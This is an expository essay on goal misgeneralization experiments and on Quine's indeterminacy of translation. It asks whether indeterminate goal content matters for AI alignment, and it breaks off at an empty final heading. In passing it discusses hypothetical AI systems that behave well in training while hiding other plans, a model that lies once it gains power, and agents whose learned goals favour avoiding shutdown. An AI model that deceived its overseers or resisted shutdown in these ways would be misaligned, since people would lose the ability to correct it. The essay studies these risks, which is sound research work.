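# Does semantic indeterminacy add anything to underdetermination in AI alignment?

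## The question and the terms it needs

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. One of the best-known alignment failures occurred in CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent (a program that chooses the character's moves) on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to play these levels well. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran skillfully to the right-hand end and often missed the coin.

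Most people would say that this agent had the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, uses it as an example of how a system can learn the wrong lesson from its training and become misaligned. The problem arose because the training levels fit "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" equally well, so nothing in them showed which goal the designers meant.

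Some philosophers have defended a much stronger claim about meaning and thought. Applied to goals, it implies that there may be no fact about which goal a system has. Even if they are right, this may not give the people who build and test AI systems anything more to worry about than the ordinary problem that training data fit many goals.

### What training settles and what it leaves open

CoinRun agents learn by reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and adjusts its behavior to get more reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the basic loop, in which the agent picks an action, receives an observation from its environment, and uses it to pick the next action.

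A trained agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks its actions. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions. For every input, the policy gives an action, or a probability for each action. The CoinRun agent's input is the picture on the screen, so its policy covers every picture the game could produce, including pictures of levels it has not yet encountered. The mapping no longer changes once training has stopped, so the policy already contained a response to the moved coin before anyone moved it.

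A *reward function* is a scoring rule, usually written $R(s, a, s')$, that takes the situation before an action, the action, and the situation after it, and returns a number. In CoinRun the function returns 10 when the character reaches the coin and 0 otherwise. The rewards shape the policy during training, but the finished policy runs without them, and the agent need not contain a copy of the scoring rule.

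Researchers also use reward functions to describe an agent they have already trained. After watching the CoinRun agent run right, they can say that it acts as if it earned its points at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call the reward function used in training the agent's intended objective, and they call the one it appears to optimize its behavioral objective. The two objectives can differ, as they did in CoinRun.

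Whether anyone notices the difference depends on the levels. The *training distribution* is the range of situations a system meets in training and how often each occurs, and the *deployment distribution* is the same for its later use. Situations unlike those met in training are *out-of-distribution*. A program generates CoinRun's levels, so the agent saw many different obstacles and layouts, but the coin's position never varied, and only that variation would have mattered.

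A small calculation shows why the training rewards could not help. Let $R$ give 10 points for reaching the coin, and let $\tilde{R}$ give 10 points for reaching the right-hand end. In a training level, an agent that gets to the end scores 10 by either rule. Now put the coin in the middle, on a ledge that the agent runs underneath. By $R$ it scores 0, and by $\tilde{R}$ it still scores 10. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn this into a general definition. Write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under $R$, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Take $R$ as the goal the designers intend and $\tilde{R}$ as a proxy for it. A level is "non-distinguishing" when

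$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, when every policy that does as well as possible by the proxy also does as well as possible by the intended goal. Training on such a level never gives the agent a reason to stop pursuing the proxy. A "distinguishing" level is one where some policy that is perfect by the proxy falls short by the intended goal. The danger is greatest when distinguishing levels are very rare in training and very common in deployment.

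The CoinRun result is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what earned it reward in training. An agent that froze when the coin was moved, or walked into the first enemy, would not qualify, because it would have lost its competence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates goal misgeneralization from "specification gaming", in which a flawed reward function or flawed training data gives the system an incentive to do what its designers do not want. The CoinRun designers rewarded what they wanted, giving ten points for the coin, but they trained the agent on too narrow a set of levels.

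Something other than the rewards must then have led the agent toward the end of the level. This influence is usually called *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to arrive at some of the functions that fit its data rather than others. Langosco and colleagues suggest that "move right" was easier to learn than "move to the coin".

### Two questions about the same agent

The coin and the right-hand end are two candidates for the agent's *goal content*, which is what its goal is directed at. Discussions of goal content conflate two questions.

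One question is what the agent will do when the coin moves. This has an answer even if nobody knows it, because the policy fixes what the agent does on every screen (or how likely it is to do each thing). Good training scores did not reveal the answer, and finding it may be hard, but we can look for it by moving the coin and watching the agent.

The other question is whether, once someone knows everything the agent would do, there is a fact about what its goal was. A complete record of the agent's play on every level the game could generate would rule out many goals, including "get the coin". It could also distinguish between more similar goals. Langosco and colleagues noticed that their agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than just moving right, so they built levels with a wall the agent could pass through. Their question was still about behavior, so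 observing the agent could answer it.

Other rival goals never lead to different behavior. Take a CoinRun-like level that is a plain strip with two ends, and an agent that always runs right as far as it can. The agent could be trying to reach the right-hand end or to get as far as possible from the left-hand one. Both goals require the same moves in every such level, so no recording of play, however long, is evidence for one over the other. One might hope to find out which goal the agent has by looking inside it, or one might think there is no fact about which goal it has.

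*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) raises the same puzzle about measuring goals. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger. We can test some of these possibilities, for example by swapping the cheese and seeing whether the mouse still comes. But Rajcic and Søgaard worry that for any description of a goal there is a slightly more detailed one, and they see no general way to tell which of the two an agent is directed at. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement of it shows only how well some formal model fits the system.

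Alignment researchers' definitions differ on whether to assume that a system has a goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines goal misgeneralization as a system that "learns an unintended goal", and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes the system as learning a goal. Langosco and colleagues write more cautiously of an agent that "appears to optimize" a different reward, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues of policies that "behave as if" they pursued the proxy. The cautious wording leaves open whether the system has a goal to be right or wrong about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses both kinds of description. It defines alignment as a propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, which concerns what a system tends to do, but elsewhere explains misalignment as having goals that conflict with those intentions.

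### Two ways for a goal to be open

Underdetermination means that the available evidence fits several hypotheses, although there is a fact about which of them is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. They could have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. We can't tell which from the total, although the shopper did buy a specific combination.

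Semantic indeterminacy means that several assignments of meaning or content fit all the facts, so no fact makes one of them the right one. The idea is most closely tied to the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued for it in the case of translation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine held that a speaker's words have no single determinate meaning for a translator to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) recounts how Saul Kripke later drew from Wittgenstein a sceptical challenge that covers thoughts as well as words. If thoughts can lack determinate content, goals presumably can too.

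### The two positions

*Deflationists* hold that alignment requires only good behavior in deployment, so indeterminate goal content makes no practical difference. Belrose and Pope (2024) reach this view in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, where they argue against the fear that AI systems will behave well in training to hide other plans. They think this fear relies on *goal realism*, the view that an inner goal explains an agent's behavior. They prefer *goal reductionism*, the view that goal talk only summarizes patterns in behavior. On their account, an AI system learns habits that different contexts trigger, and people may or may not find it useful to summarize these habits as a goal. On this view, training has succeeded if the system behaves the right way in all the situations it is likely to meet, and there is no point in asking whether it is also aimed at the right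 thing.

A deflationist can still worry about CoinRun, because an agent that runs past the coin has behaved badly, and that is a failure by the deflationist's own standard. Belrose and Pope list as an open question which patterns of behavior will gain influence in out-of-distribution situations. They claim that such questions are entirely about behavior, and that researchers can study them without first finding out what a system *really* wants.

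Their opponents think that goal content cannot be set aside so easily. They argue that if nothing fixes which goal a system has learned, nobody can say in advance what it will do when the candidate goals call for different actions. The philosopher Marcus Arvan makes a forceful version of this argument in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. A large language model can face endlessly many situations, and any test covers a tiny share of them. Arvan compares two rules a model might have learned: "tell humans the truth", and tell the truth until gaining power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, then lie. Every test before that midnight would give the same result under both rules. That date has passed, but any later date would work equally well in the example. Arvan concludes that no research on a model's behavior or internal workings can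 establish ahead of time that the model will not misbehave.

Engineers cannot test for a difference that would never show up in anything a system does, and it is fair to ask why they should worry about one. But much depends on what counts as "situations it is likely to meet." Arvan points out that no safety test has ever given a language model actual power over people, and those are the conditions under which its conduct would matter most.

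The answer to this disagreement may also depend on what leaves the goal open. In CoinRun, it was the training data. Two goals fitted the levels the agent had seen, and a new level was enough to tell them apart. Further behavior would also distinguish Arvan's two rules, since a model that followed the second would start lying when the hour came. But the agent on the strip makes the same moves whether it seeks one end or flees the other, so even the whole of its behavior leaves its goal open.

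Researchers might resolve even that uncertainty if they could examine the agent's internal workings and found, say, that it tracked only its distance from the left-hand edge. But on Quine's and Kripke's arguments, even all the physical facts about the agent, including how it came to be built, might not determine the content of its goal.

Finally, a goal can be open because of how a person words it. Arvan mentions "what's best for humanity" as a goal that developers might try to give a model, and people have never agreed on what that phrase covers. A model given such an instruction will still do something, and the people who wrote it may then disagree about whether the model did what they asked.

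## What CoinRun and maze agents learned when training left the goal open

If an agent reaches the coin on every training level, many goals besides "get the coin" would explain its success equally well. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) calls the set of all goals that fit the agent's training behavior the *training-compatible goal set*. A candidate reward function $R'$ belongs to this set if, in every situation the agent visited in training ($S_{\text{train}}$), the action the trained agent takes has the highest expected reward under $R'$.

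In CoinRun, $S_{\text{train}}$ contains only screens from levels with the coin at the right-hand end. The set of goals consistent with training therefore includes both a function that rewards reaching the coin and one that rewards reaching the end. The definition doesn't limit what a goal rewards outside $S_{\text{train}}$, so the set also includes a function that rewards reaching the coin on ordinary levels and standing still whenever the coin is in the middle, and most functions in the set are at least as odd.

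Krakovna and Kramar use this freedom to prove a result about shutdown. For simplicity, they assume that training draws the agent's goal at random from the set. Suppose a goal makes shutdown the best choice in some new situation. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent could keep returning to gives a new goal, which makes staying switched on the better choice. The new goal is still in the set because both states lie outside training. With $n$ such states, avoiding shutdown is the better choice under $n/(n+1)$ of the goals. The dispute over counting arguments is partly about whether real training resembles a random draw. CoinRun gives the assumption little support. Langosco and colleagues report the same behavior from agents trained with different random seeds (the numbers that set a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training), whereas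 random draws from such a varied set would have produced agents that behaved differently.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, compare goals in pairs instead. They say a training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* when two goals have the same optimal policies under every distribution available for training. The original CoinRun levels have this ambiguity between "coin" and "right end", because the quickest safe route to the coin is also the quickest safe route to the right end. They prove that if a training method could return any agent that performs optimally in such an environment, it may return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

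Every real training method has an inductive bias that makes some of the agents that would get a perfect score far more likely than others. Nobody can work out which ones from the definitions alone, so researchers have had to train agents to find out.

### Did the CoinRun agent notice the coin?

Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. They separately counted agents that died or got stuck as failures of competence. Such failures are easy to produce on their own by changing the contrast of the picture the agent receives, as in an example from their conference slides.

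An agent that always runs right will hit some coins by accident. To account for this, the researchers measured how often an agent would pick up a coin it couldn't see. Their agent misgeneralized less often than one that ignored the coin would, even when every coin in training had been at the end of the level. Their summary that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely" therefore looks a little too strong.

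Later work points the other way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training, and their agent got the coin on 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A script that only moved or jumped to the right got it on 55.50%. They think the small difference plausibly comes from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Making the coin invisible seems a better control than using the script, though, because the script will get fewer coins just from running into monsters.

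In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a CoinRun agent in the usual way, then trained a second program to decide at each step whether an expert should take over. When this program received the raw picture, it called the expert on 11.4% of steps with the coin present and on none without it. When it received only the agent's internal encoding of the picture, taken from the next-to-last layer, it called the expert on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without, and seemed to be responding to ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

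This evidence is indirect, because it comes from a different training run and the second program may have failed to use information that was there. The disagreement is still factual. Someone could test it by running one agent through the same levels twice, with the coin visible and then hidden, to see whether its path ever changes.

### How much variation is enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels. With a share of only 2%, the agents went for the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped further. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, even one moved coin can end the ambiguity, because a policy that runs past it is no longer optimal under the intended goal.

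When Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), they varied the levels differently, spreading the training coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level. The resulting agent went for coins anywhere, including the 80% of the level where it had never seen one. The new training levels still fitted plenty of bad goals, such as "get the coin if it is near the end, and otherwise run to the end", but the agent did not learn that one. The designers only had to change the levels enough for the learning method to arrive at the intended goal, not rule out every rival to it.

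### Through the wall

"Right end" was a loose description, because every training level ended at a wall with the coin beside it. Langosco and colleagues also built levels with a permeable end wall, where the agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time.

The result favors "move right" over "move to the wall". It also counts against a common description of the experiment, found in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which the agent navigates to the coin's original location. That location was next to the wall, and the agent kept going.

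The same network's estimates of future reward did not match the agent's moves. Langosco and colleagues used an actor-critic method, in which the "actor" chooses the moves and the "critic" estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to judge whether a move turned out better or worse than expected. The researchers collected these estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. On levels with the permeable wall, the estimates were highest when the character stood just to the left of the wall. The actor then moved the character through the wall, into places that the critic rated lower.

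The designers rewarded the coin, the critic learned to assign high value to the wall, and the actor learned to go right. Predicting what the finished agent will do doesn't require settling which of these is its goal, because the actor alone picks the moves. The critic would matter again if training resumed, because its estimates help determine which moves training makes more likely.

"Move right" also leaves open what the agent learned. The character always starts at the left, so the agent could have learned to press the right-hand button, to move away from its starting point, or to keep going in whatever direction the level extends. A mirror-image level, with the start on the right and the wall on the left, would distinguish some of these. Finer descriptions would remain open, and further levels could distinguish those that imply different moves in some situation.

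### Corner or cheese

In the maze experiments of Langosco and colleagues, the agent is a mouse that is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right-hand corner during training, the agent went to that corner in testing and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner during training, and enlarged the region in stages. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, since the corner no longer predicted the reward perfectly. The maze evidently required more variation than CoinRun did, and the definitions don't specify how much a given environment will need.

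At least one of these agents can't be described simply as seeking the corner or seeking the cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese in the top right 5×5 squares. They ran it through about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner divide at some square. It went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

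Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. Mini and colleagues correctly predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes with a statistical model that used only three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, and the straight-line distance and number of steps from the dividing square to the cheese. The straight-line distance from the dividing square mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps, which suggests that cheese nearby on the screen draws the agent even when walls make the walk long. In some mazes the agent went to neither the cheese nor the corner.

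Mini and colleagues also examined 128 grids of numbers ("channels") about halfway through the network, and found 11 in which the high values followed the cheese around the maze. When they replaced the values in those 11 channels with values recorded in a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network often sent the mouse to a chosen part of the maze. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than any of these edits, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it that the researchers did not find.

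Training left open whether the agent would go to the corner or the cheese, and this particular network learned a mixture of the two goals that depends on distance. Nobody had proposed this mixture beforehand, but researchers found it by ordinary methods and could test it in new mazes.

### Yellow things, or things that are bright in green

In a different maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a random place, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent could match the old target by color or by shape, but not by location. It went to the gem 89% of the time ($n = 102$, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). The researchers interpreted this as generalization by color. Whether it counts as a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things, and the training levels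 did not show which.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this result with over 1,000 agents. They first found a flaw in the original test. The agent receives a shrunken picture of the maze, and the shrinking made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time, so some of the apparent preference for the gem could have arisen because the agent couldn't see the line. They then built smaller mazes in which every object was visible and had a pure color, and their first agent still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

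The researchers then trained 100 agents by the same procedure, changing only the random seed. Most strongly preferred the gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green instead. An agent that was looking for yellow should have had no more reason to choose a green line than a red one.

The proposed explanation is that the network receives the picture as three separate grids, for red, green and blue light, and a yellow object is bright in both the red and green grids. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. If it relies on red, it cannot see a green line and goes to the yellow gem. If it relies on green, it sees both objects and can go for the line. In mazes with plain black backgrounds, the agents divided roughly evenly between a red line and a green one, as this explanation would predict. The strength of an agent's preference for green over red also accounted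 for a little over half of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line ($R^2$ = 0.56). Some agents did not fit the explanation. One chose the green line over the red line and the red line over the yellow gem, so it may have responded to shape as well as color.

These agents show ordinary underdetermination unusually clearly. They had the same rewards and training procedure, and nearly all were competent, but chance alone determined which goal each one appeared to pursue. In another set of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one combined high competence with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line. A designer who tested a handful of agents would probably not find one like it.

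The experiments also show that everyday words can be a poor fit for what a network has learned. "Yellow" and "line" were the obvious candidates, but for many agents the better description was "bright in the green grid", which few people would have thought to test. Even that description leaves open, for instance, whether an agent responds to brightness itself or to contrast with the background. A lighter background would help to separate the two.

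Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found, however, that shape tended to guide agents' choices more than color did. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring, some on a single object and others on two in succession. They then offered each agent a choice between two objects, for 276 pairs, most of which it had never encountered. The objects and image resolution differed from those in the earlier experiments, so it would be rash to draw a general rule about color and shape from either result.

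Brown and Young's larger finding is that the choices were orderly, although nothing in training had required this. They gave each object a score for each agent and took the probability that the agent picks object $A$ over object $B$ to be

$$\sigma\big(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the data predicted which object the agent would pick more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. An agent that had first learned to seek one object kept some attraction to that object's features after training on another. Brown and Young built a model of this process with 57 parameters, shared across all 298 agents in an enlarged collection. When they fitted it only to agents trained on one object, it predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. However, they used a single random seed for each agent, so their data cannot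 directly show how much of the variation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found would remain.

### Keys and chests

In the last experiment with Procgen, the collection of games that includes CoinRun, the agent moves through a maze, collecting keys and using them to open chests. It earns a reward for each chest it opens but none for collecting keys. Langosco and colleagues trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key is a sensible policy, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that showed the keys it already held.

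They say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this was easier to learn because keys turn up more often than rewards do. The agent could also be described as seeking keys only to open chests and badly overestimating how many it will need. A maze with keys and no chests could help test this. If the agent left the keys alone, that would favor the second description, but if it collected them, it might still be acting as though chests were about to appear. This case is harder to settle than CoinRun because a wrong goal and a wrong expectation can lead to the same moves. Making progress would require several such mazes or a look inside the network.

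### Getting agents to learn the intended goal

Armstrong and colleagues measured the CoinRun agent against a simple script in order to test a remedy. The remedy was an agent called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), which first trains on ordinary levels. It then explores 50 levels with misplaced coins, without rewards, and compares the situations it encounters with those that earned rewards in training. It uses this comparison to produce two candidate reward functions that agree on the ordinary levels but differ on the ones with misplaced coins. In CoinRun, these corresponded to "get the coin" and "go to the right".

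At that point a person can look at two images, one typical of each candidate function, and pick the one that shows success. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin on 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. A version that pursued the average of the two functions, without the human choice, got it on 65.42%. The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", overstates the result, since the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, and the result is hard to check because the algorithm is proprietary. But the method treats the problem as missing information, and one answer from a person supplied much of it.

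Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead changed the choice of training levels. They first showed why including a few levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and one training level in a thousand distinguishes the two goals. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.001 on average, so a training method that stops within 0.001 of the best possible score may never correct it. This environment is not strictly ambiguous, because pursuing the intended goal scores higher in training, but the difference is too small to matter.

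The remedy relies on *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best that any policy could do on a level:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

A second program, called the adversary, replaces the fixed mix of levels with levels where the agent's regret is greatest. If the agent always runs to the corner, the adversary will keep presenting mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the average loss is no longer tiny. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in the ideal case. When the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret everywhere. An agent whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that optimum therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$ on any mix of the available levels, including the mix it meets in deployment.

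The experiments used three grid worlds modeled on the earlier games. With ordinary training, agents kept misgeneralizing until distinguishing levels made up around 10% of the training levels in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. The 2% that sufficed in CoinRun therefore seems specific to that game. Regret-based training usually did better. In the maze with cheese in the corner, every version of it worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The strongest combination, which could edit levels and used the best possible score on each, worked at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

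Outside a toy world, the adversary has to estimate the best possible score, because nobody can supply it. In the keys-and-chests world, the estimates were poor enough that one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) introduces an estimate that identifies challenging levels better than earlier ones did, especially when combined with the paper's new way of generating levels. Even with perfect estimates, the trainers would still have to be able to produce levels that distinguish the goals and reward the right behavior on those levels.

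Where they cannot, they might at least detect a bad goal early. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a work on policies that people can read as a series of simple tests, describes an agent that learned to cross a grid with a fixed patch of lava and a goal always in the top right corner. The learned rules showed, before any new test, that the agent had not learned to reach the goal in general. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, it got stuck. This is a weaker example than CoinRun, because an agent that gets stuck has arguably lost its competence rather than pursued a wrong goal. Few networks of practical interest are also so easy to read.

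Trinh and colleagues had the agent ask for help whenever it seemed unsure of its next move. This raised its score on levels with misplaced coins, even when it asked rarely. But it seldom asked when it reached a coin in the middle of the level. It asked mostly at the far right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. An agent that asked at random moments did significantly better.

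## How indeterminacy is supposed to differ from underdetermination

Testing the agents on another level, or looking inside their networks, would help answer most of the questions that the maze and CoinRun experiments left open. Quine's indeterminacy thesis, by contrast, is about questions that would stay open after every possible test. He argued for it in relation to language, and philosophers have disagreed ever since about whether it amounts to more than an ordinary shortage of evidence.

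### Two translators and a rabbit

Quine imagined a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language and has only what the speaker says and does to go on. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit", because that is what she would have said, and then tests her guess. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, she has already worked out that "Evet" means yes and "York" means no. She points to a rabbit of a different color and asks "Gavagai?", and the speaker answers "Evet". When she asks the same question about an owl, the speaker answers "York".

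A sentence's *stimulus meaning*, in Quine's terminology, is the range of sensory stimulations that would prompt someone to accept or reject it. After enough tests, the translator can be fairly sure that "Gavagai" and "Lo, a rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning. She could still be wrong, but only as anyone who generalizes from a sample could be.

Suppose a second translator writes "Lo, an undetached rabbit part", meaning a part still attached to the rabbit, such as an ear. His translation passes the same tests, because undetached rabbit parts are present exactly when rabbits are. A translation that uses "rabbit stage", meaning a brief slice of a rabbit's life, also passes them.

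If the translators know the phrase for "is the same as", they can point to the rabbit's ear and then to its foot, and ask the speaker whether this gavagai is the same as that one. An ear and a foot are different parts, so a "yes" seems to show that the word refers to whole rabbits. Quine replied that the phrase itself needs translating. If it means "is part of the same rabbit as", the second translator would expect a "yes" too. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen this kind of test, but Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard answered that a translator can always make further adjustments, although the results may be very odd.

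There is a general recipe for such adjustments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* describes. Choose a "proxy function" $f$ that gives every object its own stand-in. Then replace each predicate $P$ with a new predicate $P^*$, chosen so that

$$P^*(f(x)) \text{ is true if and only if } P(x) \text{ is true.}$$

For example, let $f(x)$ be everything in space and time except $x$. Suppose we reinterpret "the dog" to refer to everything except the dog, and "is asleep" to apply to $f(x)$ exactly when $x$ is asleep. The two changes cancel out, so "The dog is asleep" is true on the new interpretation whenever it is true on the old one. Quine held that arguments like this give a "trivial proof" that reference is indeterminate.

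Quine also came to think that his rabbit example had misled readers. In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970), he says that it shows only that the reference of a *word* can be unsettled. The whole sentence "Gavagai" still has just one translation as far as stimulus meaning goes, because "rabbit", "rabbit stage" and "undetached rabbit part" are all appropriate on the same occasions. His main thesis was that whole sentences can have rival translations that differ in overall meaning.

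Quine's argument for this starts with physics. Suppose that theories A and B contradict each other but fit every possible observation. A physicist who accepts A wants to know what a foreign physicist believes. She can match the foreigner's reports of observations to her own, but these fit A and B equally well. More questions won't help, because she can translate the answers in line with either theory. If both translations work about equally smoothly, her choice will depend on which she happened to think of first. Quine doubted that it even makes sense to ask which theory the foreigner *really* believes.

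Quine acknowledged that this argument persuades people only to the extent that they think observation leaves physics open. Someone who thinks it leaves only the most abstract physics open need accept indeterminacy only in translating that physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Quine adds that a good translation must preserve sentences' links to observation and also the connections among sentences, such as the fact that someone who accepts one is likely to accept another. So it is far from obvious that two translations could do all this and still disagree. Quine later called the thesis about sentences a "conjecture".

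### Chomsky's objection

The linguist Noam Chomsky thought that Quine had merely described the normal condition of science. Every theory goes beyond its data, and other theories would fit the same data. We don't conclude from this that there are no facts about trees and tables, so Chomsky saw no reason to conclude that there is no fact about what a speaker means just because several translations fit everything the speaker does.

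Quine accepts much of this comparison in *Replies* (1968). Conflicting physical theories can fit all possible observations of nature, just as conflicting translation manuals can fit all possible observations of speech. A physicist answers theoretical questions from the theory she holds, and a linguist uses the manual he has adopted to say what a speaker meant.

Quine argues that the comparison fails because "theory in physics is an ultimate parameter". He means that we have no higher standard by which to judge our best physical theory, so we can only adopt it and treat what follows from it as fact. Facts about other subjects should then follow from the physical facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of temperature, where once we know the average kinetic energy of the molecules in something, there is nothing more to find out about how hot it is. But Quine thought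 that translation could still vary after we had adopted a physical theory and learned "the whole truth about nature". This is why he called the indeterminacy of translation additional to the underdetermination of physics.

The argument needs two premises. The first is Quine's physicalism, on which there are facts about a subject only if the physical facts determine them. The second is that the physical facts do not single out one translation. Chomsky could accept the first and still reject the second. Quine supports the second mostly with facts about what speakers would say in various circumstances, which are only a small part of the physical facts.

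### Empirical and physical equivalence

A. W. Moore's *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* gives a more exact version of Quine's contrast. Moore considers two incompatible accounts of the same matter, so at least one sentence is true according to one account and false according to the other. The accounts are *empirically equivalent*, which means that they are compatible with the same possible evidence, and one of them is true. The choice between them is merely underdetermined if some fact makes that account true and the other false, and indeterminate if no fact does.

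The definition depends on what counts as a fact, and here Moore follows Quine. Two accounts are *physically equivalent* if they are compatible with all the same distributions of fundamental physical states, whatever physics says those states are. In symbols, let $E(A)$ be all the possible evidence compatible with account $A$, and let $P(A)$ be all the ways of arranging the physical world that are compatible with it. For two incompatible accounts $A$ and $B$, the choice is

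$$\begin{aligned}
\text{merely underdetermined if } & E(A)=E(B) \text{ but } P(A)\neq P(B),\\
\text{indeterminate if } & P(A)=P(B).
\end{aligned}$$

Physical equivalence guarantees empirical equivalence, because any difference in the evidence would be a physical difference, but theories can be empirically equivalent without being physically equivalent. Moore's example is a pair of theories about the universe, only one of which gives it a center. The theories have different geometries, and they disagree about how bodies shrink and stretch as they move, in such a way that no measurement could tell the theories apart. Still, the bodies either shrink or they don't. Quine claims that the two translations of "gavagai" are different, because nothing in the world would have to change for one to be right rather than the other.

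Moore rejects the idea that Quine thinks there are no facts about what words refer to. If the speaker had said "gavagai" only when owls were around, both "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" would have been bad translations. The facts rule out many accounts of what a word refers to, but they don't settle the choice among those that remain.

Moore also suggests recognizing such cases by imagining that we meet people who have made the opposite choice from ours. If the choice is merely underdetermined, one side is wrong about the world, even if nobody can ever show which. If it is indeterminate, there is no fact for either side to be wrong about, and we have to say that the other people use some of their words differently. He compares this to the convention that electrons have negative charge and positrons positive. It is true that electrons are negative, but no fact determined which charge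 should get which label.

Moore mainly aims to challenge Quine. He argues that if we can separate changes of meaning from changes of view in this way, we can also separate sentences that are true purely because of their meaning (such as "all bachelors are unmarried") from those whose truth depends partly on the facts. Quine denied the second distinction. Moore does not say whether we should accept both distinctions or reject both. Quine cannot comfortably do either, but philosophers who never shared his doubts about truth by meaning can accept both.

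### Does physics have the facts that translation lacks?

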